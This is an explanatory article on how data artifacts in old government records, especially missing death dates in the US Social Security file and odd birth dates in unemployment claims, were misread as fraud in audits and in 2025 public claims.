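# How AI Audits of Old Government Records Can Mistake Data Errors for Fraud

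## What data artifacts are and how old government records acquire them

A data artifact is a pattern in data that comes from how an organisation collected, stored or converted its records, rather than from what people did. Suppose a pension register lists a woman as 140 years old because it has her birth date in 1886 but no date of death. She died long ago without ever claiming a pension, and nobody had a reason to tell the pension agency, which pays her nothing. Her listed age is an artifact, but an auditor who searches the register for everyone over 110 will find her record and may report it as a sign of fraud.

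When an old file has a gap, an automated audit can lead to a stopped benefit, a debt or an accusation before anyone looks at the case. Australia's Robodebt scheme, Michigan's MiDAS system and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal all harmed people through misread records or paperwork. None of them involved an AI auditing agent, which is a language model that explores records, writes and runs queries, and reports findings over many steps with little human direction. But such an agent has to work with the same kind of incomplete records.

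### Why old records look the way they do

An agency records what it needs to run a programme. A pension office must know whom to pay, how much, and where to send the money. Fields that don't affect payment, such as the death date of someone who never claimed, may stay empty for decades without causing the office any trouble. Payment details are more accurate because people complain when their money doesn't arrive. Accuracy therefore varies within a single record, and an auditor with a new question may need the fields that the agency neglected.

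Age makes this worse. Many agencies still run old computer systems, called legacy systems, that often have incomplete documentation. A database's schema (its tables, its fields and what each field means) may have changed several times since the first rows were entered, and the staff who remember the changes retire. The table below gives one invented row for each common kind of artifact.

| Kind of artifact | Invented row | Mistaken reading | What happened |
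|---|---|---|---|
| Missing value | born 2 March 1886; died: blank; paid: 0 | A woman of 140 is on the pension rolls | She died without claiming, and nobody told the agency |
| Placeholder value | born 1 January 1900; paid: 610 | The agency pays a man of 126 | A clerk did not know his birth date, and the form refused a blank |
| Outdated field | married (entered 1979); widow's supplement: yes | A married woman claims as a widow | Her husband died in 2004, and nobody updated the older field |
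| Changed code meaning | status: 7 (entered 1983); paid: 480 | The agency pays a prisoner | Code 7 meant "lives abroad" until 1990 and "in prison" afterwards |
| Duplicate or cross-referenced identifier | number 50233, see also 18804; same name and birth date | One man keeps two identities | He lost his card, and the agency issued a new number but kept the old one on file |
| Record lost in conversion | application form: none; paid: 700 | Someone draws a pension without having applied | The agency moved its payment data to a new system and left the scanned forms behind |
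| Figures covering different periods | declared earnings, March: 0; tax record, whole year: 12,000 | A man hid 1,000 of earnings in March | He earned all of it between July and September |

A placeholder value is a stand-in that someone enters when the true value is unknown or the agency deliberately withholds it. It is harder to spot than a blank. Software can also create placeholders. If a new database requires a date in every row, the conversion program has to fill in dates that were blank in the old system, which removes the only visible sign that the agency never knew them. A changed code is just as hard to spot. If the number 7 has changed meaning since a record was made, someone who looks it up in today's manual will find the current meaning instead of the original one.

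Artifacts also tend to come in bulk, because one default setting or faulty conversion can alter thousands of rows in the same way. Organised fraud can produce clusters of similar anomalies too, so regularity alone does not help an auditor tell artifacts from fraud.

Data matching compares records about the same people in two or more databases to find differences, so it combines the artifacts of each database. It also depends on the identifier that links the records. The economist Dean Baker, writing about a study of questionable health insurance policies, pointed out that a Social Security number may seem to appear several times because someone mistyped it.

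### Error, improper payment and fraud

Fraud is obtaining a payment, or another thing of value, by intentional deception. An error makes a payment wrong without intent to deceive, as when a claimant misreads a form, a clerk types the wrong figure, or an agency fails to update its files. An improper payment is any payment that an agency should not have made or that it made in the wrong amount, including an underpayment, whatever the cause. All fraudulent payments are improper, but *Improper Payments and Fraud*, from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, explains that some improper payments have other causes.

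US law requires an agency to include a payment in its improper-payment estimate when it cannot tell whether the payment was proper because documents are missing or insufficient, according to *Fraud and Improper Payments* (Thomas, 2026), a statement to Congress from GAO's chief scientist. A correct pension whose application form was lost in a conversion can therefore be counted in the national total. GAO's *Combating Fraud* (2026) puts that total at about $186 billion across 64 programmes in fiscal year 2025, most of it overpayments.

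Officials have confused these categories in public. In March 2025 the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said an inspector general had found more than $70 billion of fraud in Social Security, the US public pension programme. Sherman and Jacobson (2025) report in *Elon Musk claims ‘massive’ Social Security fraud* that the inspector general had counted almost $71.8 billion of improper payments from 2015 to 2022, less than 1 percent of what the programme paid out in those years. The causes included beneficiaries failing to report information and staff failing to update records.

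An earlier audit that Sherman and Jacobson describe found something closer to what most people would take for fraud: $298 million in payments after death to some 24,000 beneficiaries between 1998 and 2019. The auditors traced these payments to technicians who had not followed policy or had not searched all the available death records. The auditors identified no specific instances of fraud, but they passed the death information to investigators.

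A discrepancy alone cannot establish intent, because different events can leave the same values in a database. For example, a pension may appear to have been paid for eight months after the pensioner's recorded date of death. The pensioner's son may have kept quiet about the death and spent the money, or he may have reported it to an office that never entered it. The money may have sat untouched in a dormant account, or the recorded death may be that of a stranger whose number differs by one digit. To determine what happened, an investigator needs other evidence, such as a forged signature, a record of a phone call or the bank's list of withdrawals.

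The legal standard for fraud is a little wider than outright lying. GAO's *Fraud Risk Management* (2024) defines fraud as wilful misrepresentation and counts false statements made in deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard of the truth as wilful. Someone must still show what the person knew or chose not to find out. David Walker, a former head of GAO, told PolitiFact that intent is "the most difficult thing to prove". As Thomas notes, a court or another adjudicating body decides whether an act was fraud, so an audit query cannot make that decision.

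### Flags and what they are worth

A flag marks a record for a closer look and is not a finding of wrongdoing. A false positive is a flagged case in which the suspected wrongdoing did not occur. Precision is the share of flagged cases in which it did occur, and even a carefully designed test can have low precision if fraud is rare.

Thomas reports a preliminary GAO analysis that matched premium tax credits, a subsidy for private health insurance, against the Social Security Administration's death data. It found more than 58,000 dead people who had received the credit, about 0.4 percent of recipients in the 2023 plan year. In 7,000 instances the reported death came before the enrolment. The match may be almost perfectly precise at finding credits that went to people listed as dead, but its precision at finding fraud is unknown. Most of these people died after they enrolled, and a subsidy that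 continued afterwards may show only that nobody had told the insurer. The 7,000 are harder to explain innocently, though a mistyped number or a wrong death date would produce the same match. GAO called the results potential fraud, and a match alone cannot establish more than that.

### The case for looking

Governments have good reason to search their records anyway. Thomas cites the Small Business Administration, which screened every loan made under the pandemic-era Paycheck Protection Program before September 2020. It used a rules-based tool without AI and identified $4.7 billion in loans that went to ineligible recipients or unauthorised uses.

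The larger argument rests on GAO's estimate, based on data from fiscal years 2018 to 2022, that the federal government loses between $233 billion and $521 billion a year to fraud. This is 3 to 7 percent of average federal obligations, the sums the government committed to pay. Over the same period, agencies reported between $4.41 billion and $7.31 billion a year in fraud confirmed by a court or similar body. The low end of GAO's range is more than thirty times the highest of those figures.

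The confirmed figures are certainly too low. They leave out settlements, and the Defense Department reported $0 for fiscal year 2021 although its inspector general had reported at least $1.1 billion elsewhere. To estimate a total from the confirmed cases, GAO used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random values for uncertain quantities to produce a range of results. Its staff collected case data from the inspectors general of 12 agencies, which account for about 90 percent of obligations. They sorted the data into adjudicated fraud and detected potential fraud, and added a category for undetected fraud.

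In each run, the model drew a number of cases for each agency from the range in the data, drew a loss for each case, added up the losses and scaled them to the agency's obligations. GAO assumed that less certain cases involved smaller losses on average. To allow for false positives, it also set the loss to zero in up to half of the suspected cases that no one had accepted for full investigation. Because there are no data on undetected fraud, GAO tried 12 different models of it, including one with as many undetected cases as detected ones. GAO ran the simulation 1,000 times and took the middle 90 percent of the results as its range.

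The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) rejected the result in a letter that GAO printed with the report. Jason Miller, then OMB's deputy director for management, called the range "simply not plausible". He wrote that nobody could break the total down by agency or programme, and that GAO itself had stated in January 2023 that existing data could not determine the total amount of fraud. He added that some federal spending, such as interest on the public debt, carries little or no risk of fraud, and that excluding it pushes the rate for everything else towards the 11 to 16 percent that OMB cited for unemployment insurance during the pandemic.

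GAO answered that OMB had no data to support its exclusions, that the upper end of the range reflects high-risk periods such as the pandemic, and that nobody should apply the percentages to parts of the budget. The last reply does not fully address the objection, because if the rate is close to zero in some parts of the budget, it must be above the average in others, even if nobody can say which. But OMB's argument is strongest at the top of the range, and at 3 percent the implied rates are much less startling.

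GAO found its range in line with three outside estimates: 0.5 to 5 percent from the British government, 5 percent from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners and 6.4 percent from the University of Portsmouth. These comparisons are weaker than they look because GAO describes the British and Portsmouth figures as covering fraud and error together. Joshua Sewell of the watchdog group Taxpayers for Common Sense told Sherman and Jacobson to take the numbers with a "massive grain of salt", particularly the high end.

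OMB's position has since changed with the administration. Rowland's *OMB says fraud losses 'in the hundreds of billions' annually* quotes an OMB spokesman under President Trump who puts losses in that range but concedes that the exact figure is hard to know. GAO has no plans to update its 2024 estimate of fraud losses in spending, which excludes tax fraud. In September 2026, it published a separate estimate in *Tax Fraud*, which puts tax losses at $116 billion to $304 billion a year.

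Large losses are likely enough to justify looking for fraud, though their size is uncertain by a factor of two even by GAO's own account. But GAO's estimate is a national total built from case counts and assumptions, so it is not evidence that any particular flagged record is fraudulent. An auditor who finds 50,000 odd rows in a pension register cannot infer from the estimate that 3 to 7 percent of them are fraudulent, let alone all of them.

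### From record to penalty

An artifact usually costs someone money only after it has passed through a chain of record, query, interpretation, notice and penalty. For example, the widow in the table is listed as married because nobody has updated that field since 1979. An auditor writes a query for everyone who receives a widow's supplement and is listed as married, and the computer correctly returns her row. The mismatch is consistent with either an outdated field or a false claim, but the auditor or the software interprets it as a false claim.

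The agency sends a notice, perhaps to an address as old as the marital status on file, that gives her 30 days to prove her husband's death. She does not reply. The agency then stops the supplement, demands repayment back to 2004 and adds a fine for fraud. Each of these is an adverse action, a step that harms a person. In some systems the computer decides the case without an official, which is called auto-adjudication.

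The woman recorded as 140 years old receives no payment, so the error in her record doesn't lead to a penalty. It can still lead people to claim publicly that the government pays the dead, as happened with very similar rows in the US Social Security file.

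## Missing death dates in the US Social Security file

The US Social Security Administration (SSA) pays retirement, survivors' and disability benefits. It also issues Social Security numbers, which employers, banks and tax offices use to identify people, including many who never claim a benefit. The agency therefore keeps its file of numbers separate from its payment files. In February 2025, Elon Musk and President Donald Trump cited a count from the file of numbers as evidence that millions of dead people were receiving benefits.

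### Where the agency records a death

The agency's file of numbers, called the Numident, holds a record for each person who has received a Social Security number since 1936. Brune (2015) explained in *Death and Improper Payments*, the agency's testimony to a Senate committee, that staff worked on paper until the 1970s. The agency created the Numident in 1972 and then spent several years transcribing almost four decades of paper records into it.

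The Social Security Administration uses other databases to pay benefits. The Master Beneficiary Record covers retirement, survivors' and disability insurance. The Supplemental Security Record covers a separate benefit for people who are old, blind or disabled and have very limited means. Both go back only to the 1970s, so someone who claimed benefits and died before then may appear in neither.

The Death Master File is an extract of Numident records that contain a date of death. In *Examining Federal Improper Payments and Errors in the Death Master File* (2015), Patrick O'Carroll, then SSA's inspector general, traced the file to a freedom-of-information lawsuit that required SSA to release death records from 1980. Federal agencies that pay benefits receive the full file, while banks, insurers and credit agencies buy a reduced version. O'Carroll cautioned that a person missing from the file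 is not necessarily alive.

Death information can be lost at several points between these files. The agency learns of deaths mainly from families, funeral homes, banks and states, and Brune acknowledged that it does not always get a report for a person who draws no benefit. Staff may also enter a report in only one place. *Numberholders Age 100 or Older Who Did Not Have Death Information on the Numident* (2023), from the SSA Office of the Inspector General, describes a man born in 1895 who died in 1956. The agency paid his widow until 1973 and entered his death in the payment record but not in the Numident. Another man, born in 1901, had two Social Security numbers, and in 1988 staff recorded his death under only one of them.

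Even a death recorded in the Numident may be missing from the Death Master File. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Follow-up Review of Numident Death Information Not Included* (2024) counted 941,383 deaths that SSA had left out under screening rules meant to keep living people off the list. One rule excluded a man who died in 1962 because the son who drew survivors' benefits on his record had the same first name, even though SSA had to confirm the father's death before it could pay the son.

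### The audits of 2015 and 2023

The auditors first learned of the missing dates through a suspected fraud. A financial institution reported a man who had opened bank accounts under several Social Security numbers, two of which belonged to people born in 1886 and 1893. Neither person had a death date in the Numident, so a bank that checked the Death Master File would have found neither number.

The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Numberholders Age 112 or Older Who Did Not Have a Death Entry* (2015) identified about 6.5 million people in the Numident who were born before 16 June 1901 and had no death date. Researchers then knew of only 35 living people in the world who had reached 112. The agency had issued about 6.4 million of the Social Security numbers to process benefit claims filed before March 1972. Of these, 48,746 were for death claims, so the holders were already dead when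 the agency assigned them.

The auditors also found that in September 2014, SSA was paying 266 people whose birth dates in the file made them at least 112, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Feds Have Social Security Numbers for 6.5 Million 112 Year Olds*, which quotes the full audit. For 253 of them, other agency records indicated that the recipient was younger. The auditors thought the remaining 13 were probably that old.

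The 2023 auditors found that the earlier count of 6.5 million was too low. The 2015 auditors had direct access to the agency, but their extract inadvertently kept only records with one of two entry codes, which marked life claims and death claims filed before March 1972. This filter also largely explains why nearly all the numbers seemed to come from old claims. In the complete data, only about a third of the records had such codes.

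For the 2023 audit, which ran from September 2021 to May 2023, the auditors lowered the age cutoff and counted every record with a birth date in 1920 or earlier and no death date. They found 18.9 million, or 3.6 percent of the 531 million numbers issued. The Census Bureau estimated that about 86,000 people aged 100 or older lived in the United States in June 2021.

### From 18.9 million records to 44,000 payments

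The auditors then joined these records to other tables by looking up the same Social Security numbers there. They used each join to answer a different question about the 18.9 million people.

| Question | Table joined | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the person draw a benefit now? | Master Beneficiary Record and Supplemental Security Record | About 44,000 do |
| Has the person had a payment now or earnings in the past 50 years? | Payment records and the Master Earnings File | About 18.4 million have had neither |
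| Does SSA hold a death date in another record? | Cross-reference file of people with several numbers, and payment records | About 2.5 million deaths |
| Does another body hold a death date? | Death data from the Medicare agency and the states | About 498,000 deaths |
| Has anyone recently reported wages that SSA could not match to the holder? | Earnings Suspense File | Yes, under 139,211 numbers |

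Matching the list to payment records removes nearly all of the apparent pension fraud, leaving 44,000 recipients, or 0.23 percent of the original 18.9 million. Even if all 44,000 had died, flagging the whole list as dead people drawing benefits would produce more than 99.7 percent false positives.

There is no sign that many of the 44,000 recipients had died. Their number is about half the Census Bureau's estimate of living centenarians. The comparison is rough, because death rates at that age are high and the audit continued for almost two years after the date of the estimate. It also cannot show whether any particular recipient was alive. The 2015 auditors examined discrepancies in the records of their 266 recipients, but the methods listed for the 2023 audit include no similar review of the 44,000, so some of the payments may have gone to dead people.

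Most of the half-million people outside the 18.4 million had earnings after 1972, which is unremarkable, since a woman born in 1915 could have worked until 1980. Another file had death dates for about 3 million people. That left about 15.8 million with no benefit and no recorded death in any of the data the auditors used. Given these people's ages and decades of inactivity, the auditors inferred that nearly all of them were dead. Of the full 18.9 million, 13.3 million had birth dates in 1906 or earlier, which would have made them older than the oldest known living person.

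Payment totals also rule out payments to tens of millions of dead people. Munnell (2025), in *150-Year-Olds Aren’t Getting Social Security*, compared the 59 million Americans aged 65 or older with the 56 million payments to retired workers, their spouses and their widows or widowers. Paying 20 million dead people as well would have pushed the total far above the number of older Americans. The comparison is too coarse to detect a few thousand improper payments.

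### The claims of February and March 2025

Musk led the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a team Trump had set up to cut spending and find fraud. On 11 February 2025, he told reporters in the Oval Office that a cursory look at Social Security had found people who were "about 150 years old". Fox Business's *Musk claims there are 150-year-olds receiving Social Security benefits* reports that he presented them as recipients but gave no details.

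On 17 February Musk posted a table of everyone in the database "with the death field set to false", grouped by age. NTD's *Database Lists 12 Million People Older Than 120 Eligible for Social Security* describes more than 12 million people over 120 and more than 1,000 aged between 220 and 229. According to Fortune (2025), Musk joked that vampires might be collecting benefits. The same article repeated a story about a software default date, which could not explain anyone aged 220. Trump told a press briefing that millions of people over 100 were receiving benefits and called them "obviously fraudulent or incompetent", another Fortune (2025) article reported. Musk later told the podcaster Joe Rogan that the theft came to $100 billion a year, and on 4 March Trump repeated the age figures to Congress.

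The table listed the people the auditors had started with, but it did not match them to payment records. On 19 February, Lee Dudek said in the Social Security Administration's *Statement from Lee Dudek, Acting Commissioner, about Commitment to Agency Transparency* (2025) that these people had no death date on record and were "not necessarily receiving benefits". This was correct, but he could have made a much stronger claim, because the 2023 audit had already counted how many of them were receiving payments. After the speech to Congress, Dudek thanked Trump for highlighting the inconsistencies.

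ProPublica traced the table to Akash Bobba, a 21-year-old DOGE coder who had sorted Social Security number holders by age. According to agency officials, Bobba said he knew these people were not receiving benefits and that he had tried to tell Musk. The White House declined to comment. Frank Bisignano, who became commissioner in May 2025, has repeatedly called DOGE's work "100% accurate".

Nothing in ProPublica's account suggests that AI produced the claim. Bobba may have used an AI assistant to write his query, but a coder would hardly need one to sort people by age and leave out those with a death date. The serious mistake came afterwards, when Musk and Trump treated a list of people with Social Security numbers as a list of people receiving benefits. An AI auditing agent could make the same mistake.

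### How the agency finds dead recipients

Under the Social Security Administration (SSA)'s *Termination of Entitlement for Title II Beneficiaries* (2022), software automatically ends a person's entitlement only if the person is 115 or older, the agency has already suspended the benefit for at least seven years, and nobody younger on the same record is still entitled to benefits. Many replies to Musk left out the last two conditions and said that SSA automatically stops paying people at 115. *What dead people?*, an essay on the government's poor use of data, describes the rule the same way.

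The process, which began in September 2015, therefore closes accounts that have paid nothing for years. By itself, it would not stop a current payment to someone listed as 116 years old. Closing dormant accounts is still useful, according to an older Social Security Administration ruling, because a fraudster may be able to claim suspended benefits without much scrutiny, whereas anyone whose entitlement ended because of a presumed death must be interviewed in person.

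The Social Security Administration's *Social Security Addressing Aged Records* (2025) describes how the agency looks for dead people who are still being paid. It obtains a list of people who have not used Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, for at least three years. Staff pick out those who are 90 or older, live in the United States and still receive benefits, and then try to interview them. Unlike the DOGE table, this search combines a current payment with an independent sign that the recipient may be dead, and staff then follow up.

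The Medicare check has caught real fraud. O'Carroll told the Senate about Mary Murphy of Massachusetts, whose mother died in October 1977. Murphy kept taking her mother's federal benefits until December 2013. After a referral from the check, she pleaded guilty to theft and repaid about $350,000.

Such payments add up to a modest sum for a programme of this size. *Social Security has dead people; very few get benefits* (Fox, 2025) combines the results of at least 38 audits since 2014 that compared Social Security records with other death data. The audits found 44,152 recipients who had died or may have died, and $875 million in payments that were or may have been improper. More than half of these people came from one audit of recipients whose benefits SSA had already suspended. The $875 million total is incomplete because 23 states had not yet had their death data compared, but it covers many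 years of payments and is less than 1 percent of the $100 billion that Musk said dead people's numbers were costing every year.

### The dispute over filling in the dates

In both audits, the inspector general asked SSA to add the missing deaths. After the 2015 audit, the agency considered marking people as presumed dead, estimated the cost at $5.5 million to $9.7 million, and decided against it. Officials argued that the work would bring little benefit to their own programmes, would probably require a new regulation, and might put living people's personal details into the Death Master File. In 2023 they added that they could not record deaths for the 15.8 million people because they had no death information for them.

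The agency also said it had added 10.7 million deaths to the Numident since 2015, including more than 6 million for people over 112. The auditors found new death entries for only about 1.5 million of the 6.5 million people on their 2015 list. Both figures could be right, because the list had left out millions of people of the same age.

The SSA Office of the Inspector General replied that although the presumed death dates would be inaccurate, few of the people marked as dead would still be alive. It saw little risk in marking people as dead if they were born in the 1800s and had neither worked nor received a payment for more than 50 years. The full Death Master File listed about 137 million deaths in January 2023, so the 18 million missing deaths equaled more than a tenth of that total.

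The auditors' main evidence of harm came from the Earnings Suspense File, where SSA puts wage reports it cannot match to a person. From 2016 to 2020, employers and self-employed people reported about $8.5 billion in earnings under 139,211 of the 18.9 million numbers. One number appeared on 405 wage reports. SSA set the reports aside mainly because the personal details did not match its records. Because the Numident had no death dates for the holders, SSA did not investigate the reports as earnings after death.

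The $8.5 billion is wages and other earnings, not money stolen from Social Security. Fox infers that the workers were much younger people who probably lacked permission to work in the United States. Their payroll taxes help fund benefits they will never receive. Some mismatches may be typing errors, though a number that appears on hundreds of wage reports is harder to explain that way.

Government Executive (2015) reported that the 2015 auditors separately found 71 cases in which someone had reported more than $1,000 in earnings under the Social Security number of a person who was probably dead. None of the workers reporting these earnings appeared to have been born before June 1901. Someone had reported up to $17,100 a year under the number of a person born in 1886 who died in 1965.

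SSA's objection about cost is weak, since its estimate works out to between 85 cents and $1.50 for each of the 6.5 million people in the 2015 audit. Its stronger point is that it would be paying for work that mostly benefits banks and other agencies, while a living person would suffer the consequences of a false death entry. SSA suggested that users of the file could presume that very old people were dead. The inspector general answered that users might not have an accurate birth date. For example, a bank whose customer has stolen a dead person's number could easily have a false birth date.

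Better death data can save money. According to *What dead people?*, the Treasury prevented or recovered more than $31 million in fraud and improper payments during a five-month trial in which it had access to the full Death Master File. Those savings came from deaths already in the file, so they are weak evidence of what adding people who died in the 1950s might save.

### The 2025 clean-up

DOGE overrode the agency's earlier position in the spring of 2025. By 18 March, it said SSA had marked as dead about 3.2 million people listed as 120 or older, according to 401(k) Specialist's *SSA Pushes Back on Claims of Widespread Death Record Fraud*. In late May, it said the total was about 12.3 million and the work was finished after 11 weeks. NTD's *DOGE Says It Completed ‘Major Cleanup’ of Social Security Records* (2025) notes that DOGE had set aside some complex cases, such as people with more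 than one birth date on file.

*What dead people?* points out that DOGE had essentially carried out the inspector general's recommendation. The announcement did not claim that any of the 12.3 million had been drawing benefits.

*When government thinks you're dead, it upends lives* (Kornfield, Rein and Natanson, 2025) describes an internal document about roughly 7.3 million of the people marked as dead. They had recorded birth dates after 1871 and before March 1905, no earnings in the past 45 years and no change of address in the past 50, and they were not in a database of people receiving benefits. Staff had objected that they needed to be sure each person had died. A former senior official who worked on the project said it relied on an assumption of death instead of clear evidence.

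The assumption must have been right for almost everyone, but a wrong birth year could make it false. Suppose a clerk registering a baby born in 2004 typed 1904. In 2025 that baby would be 21 and might never have held a job, claimed a benefit or told the agency about a new address. The record would have all the features listed in the document. An agency employee told Kornfield and colleagues that staff may have miscopied babies' birth dates when issuing numbers. Such cases are probably rare, but if one in a thousand of the 12.3 million entries were wrong in this way, 12,300 living people would be on the list.

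The administration also used the death file against people it knew were alive. In April 2025, at the request of the Department of Homeland Security, SSA added more than 6,000 immigrants to the file to pressure them to leave the country. Dozens of them went to local Social Security offices, which reinstated their Social Security numbers.

### Living people recorded as dead

A false death date, unlike a blank death field, can stop a living person's pension and health insurance. The error then spreads through the Death Master File to banks, employers and landlords. People have lost their credit histories and had tax returns rejected, and those who insist that they are alive may be suspected of identity theft.

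In February 2025, a shop declined Richard VanMetter's card for a $6 sandwich, which is how the 76-year-old retired physicist found out that he had been wrongly recorded as dead. The government had taken back his last Social Security payment and stopped his pension and Medicare. An official spent more than an hour rebuilding his records, but months later he was still trying to recover his pension payments. Ten years earlier, Judy Rivers of Alabama had told a Senate panel how a false death entry reduced her to poverty, according to Government Executive's *Getting the Living Off Social Security’s Deceased List May Take Legislation* (2015).

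These errors can occur when a technician mistypes the number from a genuine death report, or when a relative, bank or government agency reports a death that has not happened. SSA accepts reports from some sources, including families and funeral homes, without further checks. It verifies reports from others, such as neighbours, before stopping a benefit. But if the person draws no benefit, staff do not verify even those reports, as Brune told the Senate in 2015.

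Brune put the number of false entries at about 9,000 a year, out of 2.8 million deaths posted. SSA reported 12,504 errors among 5.6 million postings for 2025, or 0.22 percent, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Beneficiaries Incorrectly Recorded as Deceased* (July 2026). More people were affected than in Brune's estimate, even though the error rate had fallen.

The lower rate, 0.22 percent, is not a reliable error rate for the clean-up. SSA said in March 2025 that it received a little over 3 million death reports a year, so the 5.6 million postings must have included many that were not routine. If all 12,504 errors came from the routine reports, the error rate among those was about 0.4 percent. The audit does not explain how 5.6 million postings in all of 2025 fit with DOGE's statement that SSA had marked 12.3 million people as dead by May. The rate also counts only the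 errors that SSA has discovered, and someone who draws no benefit may not notice a false entry for years.

The audit mainly examined how staff corrected errors made before the clean-up. Auditors identified 24,219 living beneficiaries whom SSA had recorded as dead at least once between January 2020 and December 2024, and drew a random sample of 175. Staff had followed the rules in 95 cases. In 78, or 45 percent, they had not documented why SSA had recorded the death or why they had removed it. In the other two, they had corrected the death record but not updated the payment record to restore benefits.

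If the sample is representative, staff failed to document why roughly 9,000 to 12,600 of the 24,219 people were wrongly recorded as dead. The auditors blamed confusing instructions, because the policy technicians usually follow does not direct them to the one that requires the documentation. Without a recorded reason, the agency cannot identify what causes these errors, and the next employee who receives a death report for the same person may not know that the last one was wrong.

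## Placeholder dates, outdated fields and missing travel records

An auditor can see that a death date is missing, but other misleading entries occur in records that look complete, such as a birth date that a clerk deliberately made up, a citizenship entry that was correct twenty years ago, or a departure with no recorded flight home. Officials misread all three kinds of records in 2025. Critics of DOGE made a similar mistake when they tried to explain why the Social Security file listed people as 150 years old.

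### The story about COBOL and 1875

Within days of Musk's remark about 150-year-olds on 11 February 2025, a technical explanation spread on social media. COBOL, an old programming language used at SSA, has no data type for dates. According to the explanation, COBOL programs therefore store a date as the number of days since 20 May 1875, so a missing birth date becomes zero and the person appears to have been born in 1875, making them 150 in 2025.

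FlowingData (2025) quotes Wired's version, which called it one possible explanation. Jacobson (2025), in *Are 150-year-old Americans receiving Social Security checks, as Elon Musk said?*, reported that experts who had worked closely with the agency found it plausible. Fortune stated it as fact on 19 February, two days after Musk had posted a table that contradicted it.

Thompson (2025), in *1875 Social Security rumor*, traces the 1875 date to ISO 8601, an international standard for writing dates. The 2016 edition tied its calendar to the day in 1875 when countries signed the Metre Convention in Paris. Thompson found no sign that programmers should use that day for unknown dates, and the COBOL standard does not mention 1875.

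Daily Kos repeated the story confidently, but it also said that if the story were true, all the 150-year-olds would have the same birthday, which anyone with the data could check. Musk's table of people with no recorded death, which Thompson transcribed, allows a rough check.

| Recorded age | People (millions, rounded) |
|---|---|
| 100 to 109 | 4.73 |
| 110 to 119 | 3.63 |
| 120 to 129 | 3.47 |
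| 130 to 139 | 3.94 |
| 140 to 149 | 3.54 |
| 150 to 159 | 1.35 |
| 160 to 169 | 0.12 |
| 170 to 179 | 0.01 |

If the system had used 20 May 1875 as a default birth date, the people assigned it would have been 149 when Musk posted the table, inflating the 140–149 age band. But that band is smaller than the 130–139 band. Software that subtracts only the years would give their age as 150, though the 150–159 band is smaller still.

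Ten-year bands could hide a modest cluster, so iter.ca's *There is no 1875 epoch* looked at single birth years in a 1 percent sample of all Social Security numbers issued before 2007. It found no spike at 1875. When SSA prepared the sample, it removed 5,935 people with birth years before 1870 and only 4 with missing birth years. At that rate, the whole file would have about 400 missing birth years, too few to account for millions of very old people.

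The way SSA stores dates is also evidence against the story. Archived copies of the Numident store each date as digits for the day, month and four-digit year, not as a count of days, so an empty field would turn into 1875 only if a programmer had chosen that year as a placeholder. It would have been a poor choice because, as Thompson notes, the agency's main payment record dates from 1962, when a person born in 1875 would have been 87 and could easily have been drawing a pension.

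Most of the very old people in the table were there because nobody had entered their deaths, as SSA's auditors had explained in 2023. The critics were right that hardly any of these people were receiving benefits, but they had guessed at the schema instead of checking it, and their guess was easy to attack. The American Spectator's *DOGE Confirms That Social Security Is a Fine Mess* correctly pointed out that the recorded birth years fall well before and after 1875. It then asked how anyone could know that these people were not being paid, which was a fair question, but the 2023 audit had already answered it.

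People who reject one guess about odd records can easily replace it with another. After refuting the 1875 story, Thompson speculated that the death field might be an old one that SSA no longer used. The table also lists more people aged 220 to 229 (1,039) than aged 190 to 199 (448). A clerk who typed 1803 instead of 1903 would create a record in the older group, but someone would have to compare the rows with the original applications to know whether that happened.

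### Impossible birth dates in unemployment claims

In April 2025, DOGE announced the results of an initial survey of unemployment claims since 2020. Fox Business' *DOGE finds thousands of fake unemployment claims* quotes its post, which listed 24,500 people over 115 who had claimed $59 million, 28,000 children aged 1 to 5 who had claimed $254 million, and 9,700 people with birth dates more than 15 years in the future who had claimed $69 million. Labor Secretary Lori Chavez-DeRemer promised to "catch these thieves", according to Bloomberg Law's *DOGE Overhypes Unemployment Audit Result, Ex-Labor Officials Say* (2025).

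Former Labor Department officials replied that states had entered some of these dates on purpose. States run unemployment insurance in the United States, and during the pandemic impostors used stolen identities to file huge numbers of claims. Such a claim is recorded under the victim's Social Security number, so if the victim later loses a job and applies for benefits, an automated check may block the genuine claim.

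The department suggested a remedy in a letter to the states, *Identity Verification for Unemployment Insurance UI Claims* (Levine, 2021). Once a state has determined that a claim is fraudulent, it can move the details to a "pseudo claim record", which clears the victim's number and keeps the impostor's details for later analysis. The letter does not tell states to change the birth date.

The best evidence that a state did so comes from a 2023 dispute. *ETA Needs to Incorporate Data Analytics Capability to Improve Oversight* (Hantz, 2023), a memorandum from the Labor Department's inspector general, flagged almost $1.3 billion in pandemic payments as potentially fraudulent because the claimants' recorded ages were under 14 or at least 100. Michigan seemed to have paid benefits to 58.5 percent of its centenarians. Rhode Island, California and Georgia had rates of about 19 to 23 percent, and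 the other 46 states averaged 1.2 percent.

The department's employment office asked the state with the 58 percent figure for an explanation. *Response to Draft Alert Memorandum* (Parton, 2023) reports that the state replied that about 90 percent of the records were pseudo records of known fraud. The state had deliberately given them much older birth dates to make them easy to find, so the figure did not mean that it had paid more than half its centenarians.

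Hantz replied that the office had supplied no evidence for the 90 percent. Even if the figure was right, Michigan had paid 5.9 percent of its centenarians, almost five times the average elsewhere. That was a good reason to examine the remaining claims. But the final memorandum kept the 58 percent figure in its main text and mentioned pseudo records only where it summarised and answered the office's objections, so a reader who stopped at the chart would have been misled.

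This exchange supports the explanation for DOGE's oldest claimants, who accounted for only 15 percent of the $382 million. The explanation for the future birth dates relies on what former officials have said. Bloomberg Law reports that states added such dates as markers, and Evermore (2025), a statement by a former Labor official, says only that the strange dates "likely" meant known fraud.

The pseudo-claim explanation is weakest for the small children, who accounted for two thirds of the money. *Elon Musk’s DOGE is claiming victory after uncovering $382 million* (Sedensky, 2025) attributes records of both toddlers and centenarians to pseudo claims, but the 2023 memo it quotes discusses only people over 100. An impostor who used a real child's Social Security number could leave the same kind of record.

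The published totals do not show how much of DOGE's list was already known. Sedensky reports that the inspector general had counted 4,895 claims by people over 100 up to April 2022, far fewer than the 24,500 people over 115 on DOGE's list. DOGE covered a longer period, and the inspector general excluded claims already flagged for other reasons, such as the use of a dead person's number. DOGE did not explain its method, so outsiders cannot compare the lists.

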